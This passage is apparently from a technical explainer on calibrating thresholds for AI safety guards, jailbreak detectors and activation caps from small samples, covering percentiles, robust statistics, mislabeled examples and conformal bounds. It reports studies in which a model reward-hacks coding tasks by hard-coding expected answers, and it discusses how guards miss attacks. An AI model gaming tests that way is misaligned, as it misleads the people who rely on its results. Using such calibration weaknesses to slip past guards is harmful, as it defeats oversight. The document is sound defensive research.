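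The enacting set has 97 completions in French, and the describing set has 18 in English. Low scores are suspicious here. In every layer, all describing completions score higher than all enacting ones, so this midpoint lies in a gap between the two sets.

With linear interpolation, the 1st percentile of 18 scores is at position 17 × .01 = .17, so it is 83% the lowest score and 17% the second lowest. The 99th percentile of 97 scores is at position 95.04, so it is 96% the second highest score and 4% the highest. Only four of the 115 completions determine the floor in each layer, and the lowest-scoring describing completion has a weight of 41.5%.

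The two percentiles don't reach equally far into the tails, although they look symmetrical. If the completions were independent, on average about 1 in 19 future describing completions (5%) would score below the lowest of the 18, and about 2 in 98 future enacting completions (2%) would score above the second highest of the 97. The completions probably aren't independent, because the search that produced them used only twelve prompts.

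Kutsyk and Zieliński then tried to get the floor from other data. They had already written 168 pairs of responses to find the direction, covering five languages other than French, six formats and three personas. In each pair, one response describes a feature such as speaking another language and the other enacts it. On these pairs, they considered a family of rules:

τ = λ · (a-th percentile of describing) + (1 − λ) · (b-th percentile of enacting)

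They fixed one rule in advance, the same midpoint as before, with a = 1, b = 99 and λ = ½. With 168 scores in each class, the 1st percentile lies between the second and third lowest scores, so the lowest score no longer affects it. They also searched for the values of a, b and λ that came closest to the floors from the 115 completions. The best fit was a quarter of the lowest describing score plus three quarters of the 75th percentile of the enacting scores.

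The ten best-fitting rules all used the 75th percentile of the enacting scores. The choice of percentile for the describing scores hardly mattered. With λ at 0.25, using the 10th percentile instead of the lowest score increased the fit's average error only from .070 to .078.

To compare the floors, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained an adapter with each and collected 500 responses. They counted how many described the behavior in coherent English (clean self-reports) and how many were in French (behavior leaks).

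| Rule | Source of the scores | Clean self-reports | Behavior leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midpoint of 1st and 99th percentiles | 168 response pairs | 4.2% | 1 of 500 |
| Midpoint of 1st and 99th percentiles | 115 completions | 16.6% | 7 of 500 |
| Best-fitting combination | 168 response pairs | 29.6% | 1 of 500 |

The same midpoint formula gave four times as many clean self-reports on one dataset as on the other. The best-fitting combination did even better, but Kutsyk and Zieliński do not recommend it as a recipe. They selected it using the 115 completions, so a developer who had only the response pairs could not have found it.

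The differences may also have little to do with the floors. When Kutsyk and Zieliński kept the floor from the 115 completions and changed the target for how strongly the adapter should align with the learned behavior, the results varied just as much. Lowering the target from .20 to .15 reduced clean self-reports from 16.6% to 1.8%, and raising it to .30 increased them to 35.2%. With no floor, they got 5.2% clean self-reports and no leaks, so in this comparison the rule they had fixed in advance did no better than using no floor.

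There is better evidence that the fixed rule is usable. With the rule applied to another model, Gemma-4-12B-it, the adapter raised the rate of correct self-reports in all four settings tested, for example from 17% to 51% of prompts for French-switching. But there was no comparison with other floors on that model, so the experiments provide little evidence about which percentiles are best.

### Caps set well inside the normal range

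A high percentile makes sense for a gate or a blocking guard, which should not affect ordinary inputs. An activation cap can use a much less extreme threshold, because the cap barely changes activations that are only slightly past the threshold.

Lu and colleagues tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their 912,000 projections as the cap. A cap at the 1st percentile would affect only the most unusual activations. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities, and cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. That percentile is also close to the average projection of the model in its usual assistant role. If those projections are spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the cap, so the cap slightly changes many ordinary activations.

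The sample is so large that the method of calculating the percentile makes no difference. But Lu and colleagues chose which percentile to use, along with the layers, on the same 1,100 jailbreak prompts and four capability benchmarks they report results on. The reduction on new jailbreaks could therefore be somewhat smaller, although they also found that the cap prevented harmful responses in several longer conversations.

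Meek, Cox and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, 2026) used caps with far less data. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. They gave the model Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. They found a direction u that separates sentences in which the model plans a hack from sentences in which it declines to. A high projection on u suggests hacking, so their cap lowers any projection above τ to τ, the opposite direction from Lu and colleagues' cap. They tried a cap partly because the highest projection in a stretch of reasoning predicted a hack better than the average did. Subtracting a fixed multiple of u from every reasoning token reduced hacking about as much as the stricter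 caps did.

They looked for values of τ that separated hacking from other reasoning, and used eight validation runs to choose the thresholds, the layer and other settings. They then tested five caps on 30 tasks, with two runs each. They also had the model solve the original versions of the tasks, whose tests are correct, to check that the caps did not make it worse at programming.

| Cap τ | Runs with hacking | Honest submissions | Original tasks solved |
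| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |

Any cap from −4 to −16 kept hacking at 5% or less, so the exact threshold didn't matter much, which is probably why eight validation runs were enough to choose a workable range. Neither those runs nor the 60 test runs would be enough to find the best value in that range. The 90% confidence interval for hacking is 1% to 10% at a cap of −8 and 0% to 4% at −12. For the share of original tasks solved, the intervals extend roughly nine percentage points either way, so a small loss of capability could have gone unnoticed.

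Even when the exact threshold matters little on one kind of task, it may still be wrong for another. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to questions in ordinary language, the activations had a different distribution, so they set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds. With the direction they had optimized for programming, a cap of −4 had cut hacking on the programming tasks from 27% to 3%, but a cap of −3 on the new questions reduced hacking only from 42% to 34%.

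They then optimized a direction for the new questions. With this direction, it took a cap of −15 to reduce hacking to 23% and a cap of −25 to reduce it to 18%. Here a stricter cap did make more answers unusable, raising their share from 4% to 8% at −25.

### Quantiles, deviations and maxima compared

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried all three kinds of single-class rule in one guard. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept 134 features that respond to jailbreak topics and gave each its own threshold. The candidate thresholds were a high percentile of the feature's activations, such as the 90th, 95th or 99th, the mean plus a multiple γ of the standard deviation, and the largest activation. A feature fires on a token when its activation exceeds the threshold,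 and the guard uses the number of features that fire to decide whether to block a prompt.

They tested the guard on 250 harmful and 250 safe prompts and report the best threshold rule for each way of blocking:

| Guard blocks a prompt if | Best threshold | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| any feature fires once | mean plus 3.5 SD | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| features fire at least 8 times | mean plus 3 SD | 82.8% | 41.2% |
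| at least 8 features fire on one token | mean plus 2.5 SD | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| features fire at least 10 times | mean plus 3 SD | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| all 134 features fire | 95th percentile | 0% | 0% |

Setting the threshold at the mean plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations worked best in every case except the last, where the guard blocked nothing. This is weak evidence that the rule is better in general. Aswal and Hudelot chose the best rule in each case by its results on the test prompts and report only that rule, so the percentile rules may have done almost as well or much worse.

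The way they calculated the thresholds also put the other rules at a disadvantage. They took the activations from 1,500 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. With the threshold at the maximum, a feature fires only if it is more active than on any of those prompts, which will rarely happen in a new attack. A percentile threshold can be too low instead. If a feature is inactive on more than 99% of tokens, its 99th percentile is zero, and even the slightest activation counts as firing. The mean plus a few standard deviations stays above zero and so ignores weak activations.

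When any single feature can trigger the block, the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of features and the length of the prompt. In a 30-token prompt, 134 features have about 4,000 chances to fire. If each feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on each token of a safe prompt, and these events were independent, the guard would block 98% of safe prompts of this length.

### When to use an extreme and when a quantile

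An extreme is the right choice when the sample is too small for the percentile the developer wants. With twenty harmless examples and a 5% target, or a hundred and a 1% target, the largest score is about the right threshold, since a new harmless input exceeds it with probability 1/21 or 1/101. Computing the threshold as a percentile instead has no benefit and makes the result depend on the software used.

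The highest score is also the right choice of threshold when the examples are cases the classifier must get right, rather than a sample. Suppose a company keeps a list of legitimate requests that its guard once blocked by mistake, and has promised customers not to block them again. The threshold then has to be at least as high as the highest score on the list. In both cases the developer should reread the few highest-scoring examples, because one attack mislabeled as legitimate can determine the threshold.

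The main drawback of placing the threshold at an extreme is that the expected error rate changes with the number of examples. At the largest of n harmless scores, the average false-positive rate is 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% for twenty examples and 0.1% for a thousand. Each added harmless example raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged, so as a team keeps adding them, its guard will miss more and more attacks, even if nobody intended it to. A percentile aims for the same false-positive rate at any sample size, so it is the better rule for a calibration set that will grow.

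A percentile also makes sense once several examples lie beyond it. It takes about 200 harmless examples to have ten above the 95th percentile and about 1,000 to have ten above the 99th. A single mislabeled example then shifts the threshold by at most one rank, and neighboring scores are usually close together. Schwarz set thresholds at the fifth percentile of 100 harmful requests, leaving five requests below each threshold, which is low but much better than one.

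Between these sizes, a developer can choose a rank directly. With 60 harmless examples and a target of 5%, the third largest score is a natural threshold, because a new harmless input exceeds it with probability 3/61, or 4.9%.

The other rules suit narrower cases. A midpoint works when the classes are clearly separate and both kinds of error are about equally bad. When the classes overlap, a developer should usually count the errors on both sides and choose the threshold that minimizes their sum, weighted by how bad each kind is, or maximizes a measure such as F1, though this also has problems with few examples. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation uses every score, so it varies less from sample to sample than the maximum does when scores are roughly normal. But a developer can't tell from twenty scores whether the upper tail is normal, and needs other evidence, such as a large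 set of scores from similar traffic.

For the invented guard, a developer who wants no more than 5% false alarms on average should set the threshold at .78, even though it catches only three of the eight harmful inputs. If that is too few, switching to a percentile that gives a lower threshold won't help, because it allows more false alarms. The developer needs more harmless examples, particularly of the kinds that might score between .41 and .78, where the rules give different decisions.

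## When one example sets the threshold

Removing the harmless input that scored .78 moves some of these thresholds much further than others. Statisticians measure this sensitivity in two ways. The breakdown point is the smallest share of a sample that, if corrupted, can move an estimate without limit. Influence is how far a single example moves the estimate, which depends on the example's score.

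### Breakdown point and influence

*Breakdown and Groups* gives a formal definition of the breakdown point that goes back to Donoho and Huber (1983). If an adversary may replace k of the n scores with any values, the breakdown point is k/n for the smallest k that lets them push the threshold as far as they like. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the definition applies to them directly. For scores between 0 and 1, the equivalent is pushing the threshold so close to 1 that the guard catches nothing.

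If the threshold is the largest harmless score, the adversary can break it by replacing one score, so the breakdown point is 1/n, or 5% for twenty scores. If the threshold is the r-th largest, the adversary has to replace r scores. The breakdown point of a percentile p is therefore about 1 − p in a large sample. With 1,000 scores, ten corrupted scores break the 99th percentile and fifty break the 95th. With twenty scores, one corrupted score breaks either percentile, because linear interpolation gives the largest score some weight in both. One corrupted score also breaks a threshold set at the mean plus k standard deviations, since a single huge score makes both huge.

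A more robust rule replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance between the scores and their own median:

t = median + k · 1.4826 · MAD

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, explain that multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. The twenty harmless scores have a median of .18 and a MAD of .085, so k = 3 gives a threshold of .56. The adversary would have to replace ten of the twenty scores to break this rule. This 50% breakdown point is the highest possible, because the uncorrupted scores must be in the majority.

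Influence shows differences that the breakdown point misses. If the score of .78 rises slightly, the maximum rises by the same amount, the 99th percentile by 81% of it and the 95th percentile by 5%. For the mean plus k standard deviations, the rate at which the threshold rises with a score x is

1/n + k · (x − mean) / ((n − 1) · SD)

which is 58% at x = .78 and approaches 72% as x grows. The median and the MAD don't change at all. The table shows each threshold for the full set, without the .78 and with a score of .99 in its place.

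| Rule | All twenty scores | Without .78 | With .99 instead of .78 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest harmless score | .78 | .41 | .99 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | .72 | .50 | .85 |
| 99th percentile | .71 | .40 | .88 |
| Median plus three scaled MADs | .56 | .48 | .56 |
| 95th percentile | .43 | .37 | .44 |

The mean-based rule is also sensitive to very low scores. On the log-odds scale, it gave a threshold of .815 for the twenty inputs. If the lowest score were .0001 instead of .04, as it might be for an input more obviously harmless than the rest, the standard deviation would roughly double and the threshold would rise to .98, where the guard catches none of the harmful inputs.

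The MAD rule's threshold still depends somewhat on whether the sample includes an outlier, as the change from .48 to .56 shows. *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* (2025) found that outliers inflate the MAD in larger samples too, and that they also shift the median if most of them are in one tail. If more than half of the scores are identical, which can happen with a language model that gives only a few distinct scores, the MAD is zero and the threshold is the median.

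High scores have little effect on the MAD rule's cutoff, whether or not they are mistakes. If scores for harmless inputs have a long upper tail, the rule may flag many ordinary inputs. It doesn't limit the false-positive rate, so it is more useful for finding scores to check than for setting the threshold.

### How outliers hide themselves

A common outlier test flags any score more than 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean. But an outlier inflates the standard deviation, so the test can miss it, a problem called masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of five length measurements, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, with the fourth mistyped as 63.1. The error raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from .035 to 25.41. The mistyped value is then only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, the maximum possible in a sample of five. It is 1,277.5 scaled median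 absolute deviations (MADs) from the median.

In the invented set, the score of .78 is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a cutoff of 3 would flag it. If the developer adds another harmless input that scores .80, the two scores are only 2.6 and 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and neither reaches the cutoff. A threshold set at the mean plus three standard deviations rises to .87, where the guard catches two of the eight harmful inputs. The same two scores are 4.4 and 4.6 scaled MADs above the median, so the robust check flags both.

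Grubbs' test is a formal version of the check based on standard deviations. According to *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, it is meant for a single outlier in roughly normal data, and other tests are better if there may be several. For twenty scores, the critical value at the 5% level is 2.71. The input at .78 is 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, well above that value, but on the log-odds scale it is 2.78, barely above it. A significant result only means that the score would be surprising if harmless scores were normally distributed. Guard scores often aren't, and the test can't tell a mislabeled attack from an unusual but legitimate request.

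### Leaving out one example at a time

A developer can measure how much a threshold depends on any single example by leaving out each one in turn and recalculating, which takes twenty recalculations for the invented set. The developer should report the lowest and highest thresholds, with the operating point at each. The counts below cover all twenty harmless and eight harmful inputs, including the one left out when setting the threshold.

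| Rule | Lowest threshold | Harmless, harmful flagged | Highest threshold | Harmless, harmful flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest harmless score | .41 | 1 of 20, 7 of 8 | .78 | 0 of 20, 3 of 8 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | .50 | 1 of 20, 7 of 8 | .74 | 1 of 20, 4 of 8 |
| 99th percentile | .40 | 2 of 20, 7 of 8 | .71 | 1 of 20, 4 of 8 |
| Median plus three scaled MADs | .48 | 1 of 20, 7 of 8 | .59 | 1 of 20, 6 of 8 |
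| 95th percentile | .37 | 2 of 20, 8 of 8 | .45 | 1 of 20, 7 of 8 |
| Second largest harmless score | .36 | 2 of 20, 8 of 8 | .41 | 1 of 20, 7 of 8 |

When the threshold is the largest score, nineteen of the twenty recalculations give .78 and one gives .41. With the MAD rule, leaving out the .78 has the same effect as leaving out the .27. The second largest score is the most stable threshold, but it produces twice as many false alarms on average as the largest, so its stability doesn't make it better.

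Leaving out one example at a time can miss a problem that involves several. If the set contained the scores .78 and .80, leaving out either one would barely change the maximum, but leaving out both would lower it from .80 to .41. Paraphrases of one prompt often cause this, so a developer should leave out each family of related prompts together.

The check also can't detect what is missing from the set. If the developer had never collected the input that scored .78, the largest score would have ranged only from .36 to .41, and the threshold would have looked stable even if such inputs were common in use. When the range is wide, the threshold probably depends on one example, but a narrow range is only weak evidence that the threshold is right.

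### A cutoff from fourteen models

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) applied this check to a tool that tests whether someone has removed a language model's safety training. The tool measures, in standard deviations, how far apart the model's activations are for harmful and harmless prompts. A model passes if its separation is above a cutoff. The fourteen calibration examples were whole models: seven ordinary instruction-tuned models, two base models that never had safety training, and five that people had altered to make them refuse less.

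Messenger left out each model in turn, recalculated the cutoffs as midpoints between categories, and used them to classify it. This put ten of the fourteen models (71%) in the right category, and the cutoff for passing ranged from 2.97 to 4.55. At 2.97, three of the seven base or altered models would pass, and all three complied with at least 93% of harmful test prompts. At 4.55, only one would pass, but the cutoff would be right at the score of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

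Messenger doesn't report which model caused the high end of the range, but the published scores suggest it was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Its separation is 1.39, while the other instruction-tuned models score 4.55 or more. The higher of the two scores for models with their refusal direction removed is 4.54, so the midpoint with Mistral included is 2.97. Without Mistral, the midpoint is between 4.55 and 4.54, which rounds to 4.55.

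Mistral's label was correct in that it is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, but it complied with 95% of the harmful prompts, so Messenger considers the label misleading. Whether Mistral should pass depends on whether "pass" means that nobody has tampered with the model or that the model refuses harmful requests, and no outlier test can settle which meaning to use.

### Mistakes and rare cases

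An extreme harmless score can have three causes, and each calls for a different response.

The harmless label on the input at .78 may be wrong. If that input is really an attack, the largest harmless score is .41, and a guard with that threshold catches eight of nine harmful inputs.

The measurement may be wrong. For example, the scoring script may have cut off the end of the prompt or included text from the previous one. The developer should then fix the script and score the input again, which keeps all twenty examples. They should also check that the deployed system doesn't make the same error. If it also cuts off long prompts, the input will score .78 in deployment, and the developer will have to account for that score when setting the threshold.

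The example may also be harmless and correctly scored but rare, such as a student's detailed question about how a well-known break-in worked. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a similar case in a dataset of the body and brain weights of 28 animal species. Three stand out because they are dinosaurs. Their measurements are right, but they belong to a different population. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating outliers rather than simply deleting them.

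Deleting a rare harmless input hides real false alarms. Without the harmless input that scored .78, the threshold is .41 and the developer can report no false alarms on the other nineteen. But the guard will still flag similar requests. If 1 in 20 harmless requests is like the deleted one, a service that gets 100,000 harmless requests a day will wrongly flag about 5,000 of them.

Automatic filters for wrong labels can go wrong in the same way. Many of them train a classifier and flag labels to which it gives low confidence. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) show the problem in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, using a toy dataset where one class makes up only 10% of the examples. They mislabeled five examples in each class. The ten examples that the filter ranked as most likely to be mislabeled were all from the small class, because the classifier was less confident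 about that class in general. When they calibrated the classifier's confidence first, the filter flagged examples from both classes. But calibration needs correctly labeled data, and a few dozen examples are hardly enough.

### Deciding whether to exclude an example

Excluding one example can more than double the measured detection rate, so the developer needs a procedure that doesn't depend on which result they prefer.

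Before looking at the scores, the developer should write down what justifies excluding an example or moving it to another class. The list usually needs only two reasons: new labelers disagree with the original label, or the deployed system doesn't reproduce the score. An unusually high score should not count as a reason. The developer should also define the labels precisely enough to avoid a dispute like the one about Mistral, and decide in advance what happens when the labelers can't agree. A reasonable default is to keep the example in its original class.

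People who know neither the scores nor the original labels should relabel every example, harmful and harmless, in random order. Rechecking only the highest-scoring harmless examples is quicker but introduces a bias. Labelers will disagree about some borderline examples by chance, and if a developer removes the ones whose labels change, the threshold can fall but not rise. With twenty or even a hundred examples, relabeling all of them is practical.

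Finally, the developer should report both thresholds and the reason for choosing one, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the disputed example. For the invented guard, the developer would report a threshold of .78 with all twenty harmless examples and .41 without the disputed one, with the operating point at each. The developer would add that the lower threshold causes a false alarm if the disputed example is harmless.

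If the example is genuine, the developer keeps it. They can then accept the higher threshold, send inputs that score between .41 and .78 to a reviewer, or improve the classifier on this kind of request and recalibrate it with new examples.

### Why hidden attacks usually raise the threshold

In larger sets, some labels may be unchecked, and a few attacks may remain among the examples labeled harmless. Suppose a developer has 200 examples labeled harmless and sets the threshold at the tenth largest score, expecting an average false-positive rate of 10/201, or 5.0%. Six of the examples are really attacks. If all six score above the threshold, the threshold is the fourth largest of the 194 harmless scores, and the average false-positive rate is 4/195, or 2.1%. If all six have the lowest scores in the set, the threshold is the tenth largest of the 194, and the rate is 10/195, or 5.1%. The hidden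 attacks can therefore make the threshold much too high but only slightly too low.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version for conformal outlier detection, which sets the threshold at a rank in the same way. With n₀ harmless examples, n₁ hidden attacks and a target of α, the average false-positive rate is at most

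α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F₁)

where F₁ is the expected share of hidden attacks that score at or below the threshold. In the example with six high-scoring attacks, F₁ is zero and the formula gives 2.1%. The rate stays within the target as long as hidden attacks exceed the threshold more often than a share α of the time, which nearly any useful classifier should achieve.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) uses a similar result and describes the method as failing safe, because contamination reduces detections but doesn't produce false discoveries. This kind of safety doesn't suit a guard, because each lost detection is a missed attack. The paper also lists cases where the limit on false alarms can fail: the hidden items have low scores, somebody planted them deliberately, or they were also in the data used to train the score.

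Strict targets tolerate less contamination. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, study prediction intervals, whose width depends on a percentile of scores, and show exactly how far contamination can move that percentile. If δ is the share of contaminated examples, their result implies that a threshold meant to flag a share α of harmless inputs may flag as little as

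(α − δ) / (1 − δ)

With a target of 5%, this is 4.0% when 1% of the examples are hidden attacks and 2.1% when 3% are. Once δ reaches α, the breakdown point of the percentile, the threshold can rise without limit. A 1% target can therefore break down if one in a hundred harmless labels is wrong.

Bashari and colleagues measured the effect on six image datasets with a target of 1%. They compared three ways of handling hidden outliers: leaving them in, deleting as many of the highest scores as there were outliers, and having someone label the fifty highest-scoring examples and removing only the confirmed outliers.

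| Share of hidden outliers | False alarms, all left in | False alarms, top scores deleted | False alarms, top fifty labeled | Extra detections from labeling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

Deleting the top scores without checking them led to up to 3.6 times as many false alarms as intended, because some of the deleted examples were genuine. According to *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deleting the top share τ of scores can raise the false-positive rate by at most τ plus the share of contamination. With twenty examples, deleting only the highest score means τ = 5%, which is as large as a typical target false-positive rate.

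Labeling only the top scores works well for large sets, but the supporting theorem guarantees little for small ones, which is another reason to relabel a small set completely. The theorem allows the false-positive rate to exceed the target by 1/(n₀ + 1), which is about five percentage points for twenty examples. It also assumes that the developer labels no more than α(n + 1) examples, which in this case is one.

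### Correcting for a known share of wrong labels

If relabeling isn't possible, a developer who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can adjust the threshold. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what happens without an adjustment. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless inputs and 2 for harmful ones, and 15% of the examples labeled harmless are really harmful. The threshold that flags 5% of the examples labeled harmless is 2.52, but the threshold that flags 5% of truly harmless inputs is 1.645. At 2.52, the guard flags only 0.6% of harmless inputs, and it catches 30% of harmful ones instead of 64%.

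Their correction uses the share of truly harmless examples among those labeled harmless, m₀, and among those labeled harmful, m₁. At a threshold c, the false-positive rate measured with the wrong labels is too high by

(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) · (G₀(c) − G₁(c))

where G₀(c) and G₁(c) are the shares of examples labeled harmless and harmful that score at or below c. All of these scores are observable, so the developer can estimate the excess without any correct labels. The original Neyman-Pearson algorithm picks a rank that keeps the false-positive rate below its limit with a chosen confidence. Yao and colleagues subtract the estimated excess from the algorithm's upper bound on the rate, which usually allows a lower threshold.

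One experiment tested the correction for wrong labels on a set of emails, with ordinary emails as the class to protect and 5% of the labels in each class made wrong. The goal was to flag at most 10% of ordinary emails, with a 10% risk of exceeding that limit. Without the correction, a random forest almost never exceeded the limit and missed 15.2% of spam. With it, the random forest exceeded the limit in 8% of runs and missed 12.0% of spam. For logistic regression, the correction reduced the share of spam missed from 27.2% to 20.5%.

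Overestimating the share of wrong labels is risky. In a simulation with 5% wrong labels in each class, Yao and colleagues assumed 7% instead. Against a target of 10%, the threshold exceeded its limit in 13.6% of runs with 200 examples per class and in 46.2% with 2,000. More data made the problem worse because the thresholds clustered more tightly around the wrong value. Even an unbiased estimate of the share of wrong labels was not good enough, since it is too high about half the time. The developer needs an estimate that is almost certainly too low, and will lose some detections as a result.

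The method also needs more data than many safety teams have. It splits the examples labeled harmless into three parts, and the part that sets the threshold needs at least 59 examples for a 5% limit with 95% confidence. If the three parts are equal, the method needs at least 177 examples labeled harmless.

The correction also assumes that labeling errors don't depend on the input, so that a mislabeled attack is as likely to score high as any other attack. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), which recovers the correct threshold from a known error rate in a similar way, makes the same assumption. This assumption is often doubtful in safety data, because people mostly mislabel attacks that look harmless, and a classifier may give those low scores too. If it does, the wrong labels raise the threshold less than the formula implies, and the corrected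 threshold is too low. A developer who suspects this would do better to leave the threshold uncorrected and check the labels instead.

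## What a small sample can guarantee about false alarms

Even if every label is right, a different calibration set of twenty harmless inputs would probably give a different threshold, with a different false-positive rate on future traffic. The developer can't observe their threshold's true rate, but they can calculate how likely it is to be high using only the number of examples and the threshold's rank.

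### How the true rate varies between samples

Suppose the n harmless scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the threshold is the r-th largest of them. Let F be the true false-positive rate, the share of all harmless inputs that score above this threshold.

To find the probability that F is greater than some value x, consider the highest-scoring share x of all harmless inputs, for example the top 10%. If at least r of the n examples come from this top group, the r-th largest score does too, and no more than a share x of harmless inputs can score above it. F is greater than x only if fewer than r examples come from the top group. Each example has probability x of coming from it, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

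P(F > x) = Σ C(n, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, …, r − 1

This is the upper tail of a Beta(r, n − r + 1) distribution, which has mean r/(n + 1). Only the number of examples from the top group matters, not the shape of the score distribution, so the result holds for any classifier with continuous scores.

When the threshold is the largest score, only the term for j = 0 remains:

P(F > x) = (1 − x)^n

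With twenty examples, the true false-alarm rate is above 10% with probability .9^20, or 12.2%. Setting (1 − x)^20 equal to .05 gives x = 13.9%, so the true rate is at most 13.9% in 95% of samples of this size.

| Threshold in the invented set | Measured rate | Average true rate | 95% upper bound | Chance of exceeding 5% | Chance of exceeding 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .78 (largest of 20) | 0% | 4.8% | 13.9% | 36% | 12% |
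| .41 (second largest of 20) | 5% | 9.5% | 21.6% | 74% | 39% |

At both thresholds, the measured rate is nearly five percentage points below the average true rate.

These figures hold only if the developer chooses the rank before looking at the scores. Suppose they look first, decide that the highest score, .78, must be a fluke, and delete it. The new threshold, .41, is the largest of the remaining nineteen scores, and the formula for the largest of nineteen gives an average false alarm rate of 5.0% and an upper bound of 14.6%. But .41 is the second largest of the original twenty, so the correct figures are still 9.5% and 21.6%. The examples must also be independent, so a set of paraphrases counts as one example.

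### From factory output to classifiers

According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), the Princeton statistician Samuel Wilks developed the calculation in 1941 to meet a need expressed by Walter Shewhart, the founder of statistical quality control. Manufacturers wanted limits that would contain a stated share of their output, which statisticians call tolerance limits, but they couldn't always assume that the output was normally distributed. Wilks showed that two order statistics from a large enough sample can serve as these limits with a known level of confidence.

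A guard's threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit. The table *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits* gives the sample sizes at which the smallest or largest value in a sample can serve as that limit.

In 1942, Wilks extended the method to predict how many observations in a second sample would lie beyond a limit set from the first. If the threshold is set at the largest of n harmless scores, the probability of no false alarms among the next N harmless inputs is n/(n + N), because the highest of all n + N scores must be among the first n. With twenty calibration examples, the probability of no false alarms in the next hundred harmless inputs is only one in six.

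Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned the calculation into a procedure for classifiers. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any method that outputs a score. For a limit α on false alarms and an accepted risk δ of exceeding it, the steps are:

1. Split the harmless examples at random into two halves.
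2. Train the classifier on one half, together with all the harmful examples.
3. Score the n examples in the other half and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank k, calculate v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n−j), summed over j = k, …, n. This is the highest possible probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α when the threshold is the k-th lowest score.
5. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

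The formula in step 4 is the same as P(F > α) above, except that it counts ranks from the bottom. Choosing the smallest k gives the lowest threshold that meets the condition, so the guard catches as many attacks as the limit allows.

A developer can also repeat the procedure with several random splits and let the resulting classifiers vote. In simulations this reduced errors on the other class and made them less variable, but the theorem covers only a single split.

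Tong and colleagues compared the umbrella algorithm with the obvious rule of taking the lowest threshold whose measured false-positive rate is within the limit. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 examples of the class to protect. With a limit of 5%, the obvious rule kept the true rate below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept it below 5% in at least 95% of them. With 500 harmless examples, the obvious rule sets the threshold at the 26th largest score and the umbrella algorithm sets it at the 17th largest. This higher threshold lowers the average true rate to 3.4% so that the rate rarely exceeds 5%.

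A developer who trains a classifier on ten of twenty harmless examples has ten left to set the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among those ten, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 25.9%. A team that buys a trained classifier can use all twenty to set the threshold.

Tong and colleagues also applied the method to forecasting state-led mass killings, where the aim is to limit misses. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing, and they used half of those for training. With the remaining 30, the lowest limit on the miss rate that anyone can certify with 90% confidence is 7.4%. For a random forest, they suggest a limit of 20% if political scientists want false alarms in no more than 40% of the cases that did not precede a mass killing.

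### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction needs a weaker assumption and gives a weaker guarantee. The name refers to the split between training and calibration data. For a limit α, the threshold is the harmless score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives an equivalent rule for a spam filter: flag a message if it scores above the r-th largest score of the legitimate emails, with r = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, rounded down.

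In the invented set, a limit of 5% gives k = ⌈19.95⌉ = 20 and a threshold of .78. A limit of 10% gives k = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19 and a threshold of .41. A limit of 1% gives k = 21, but the set has only 20 scores.

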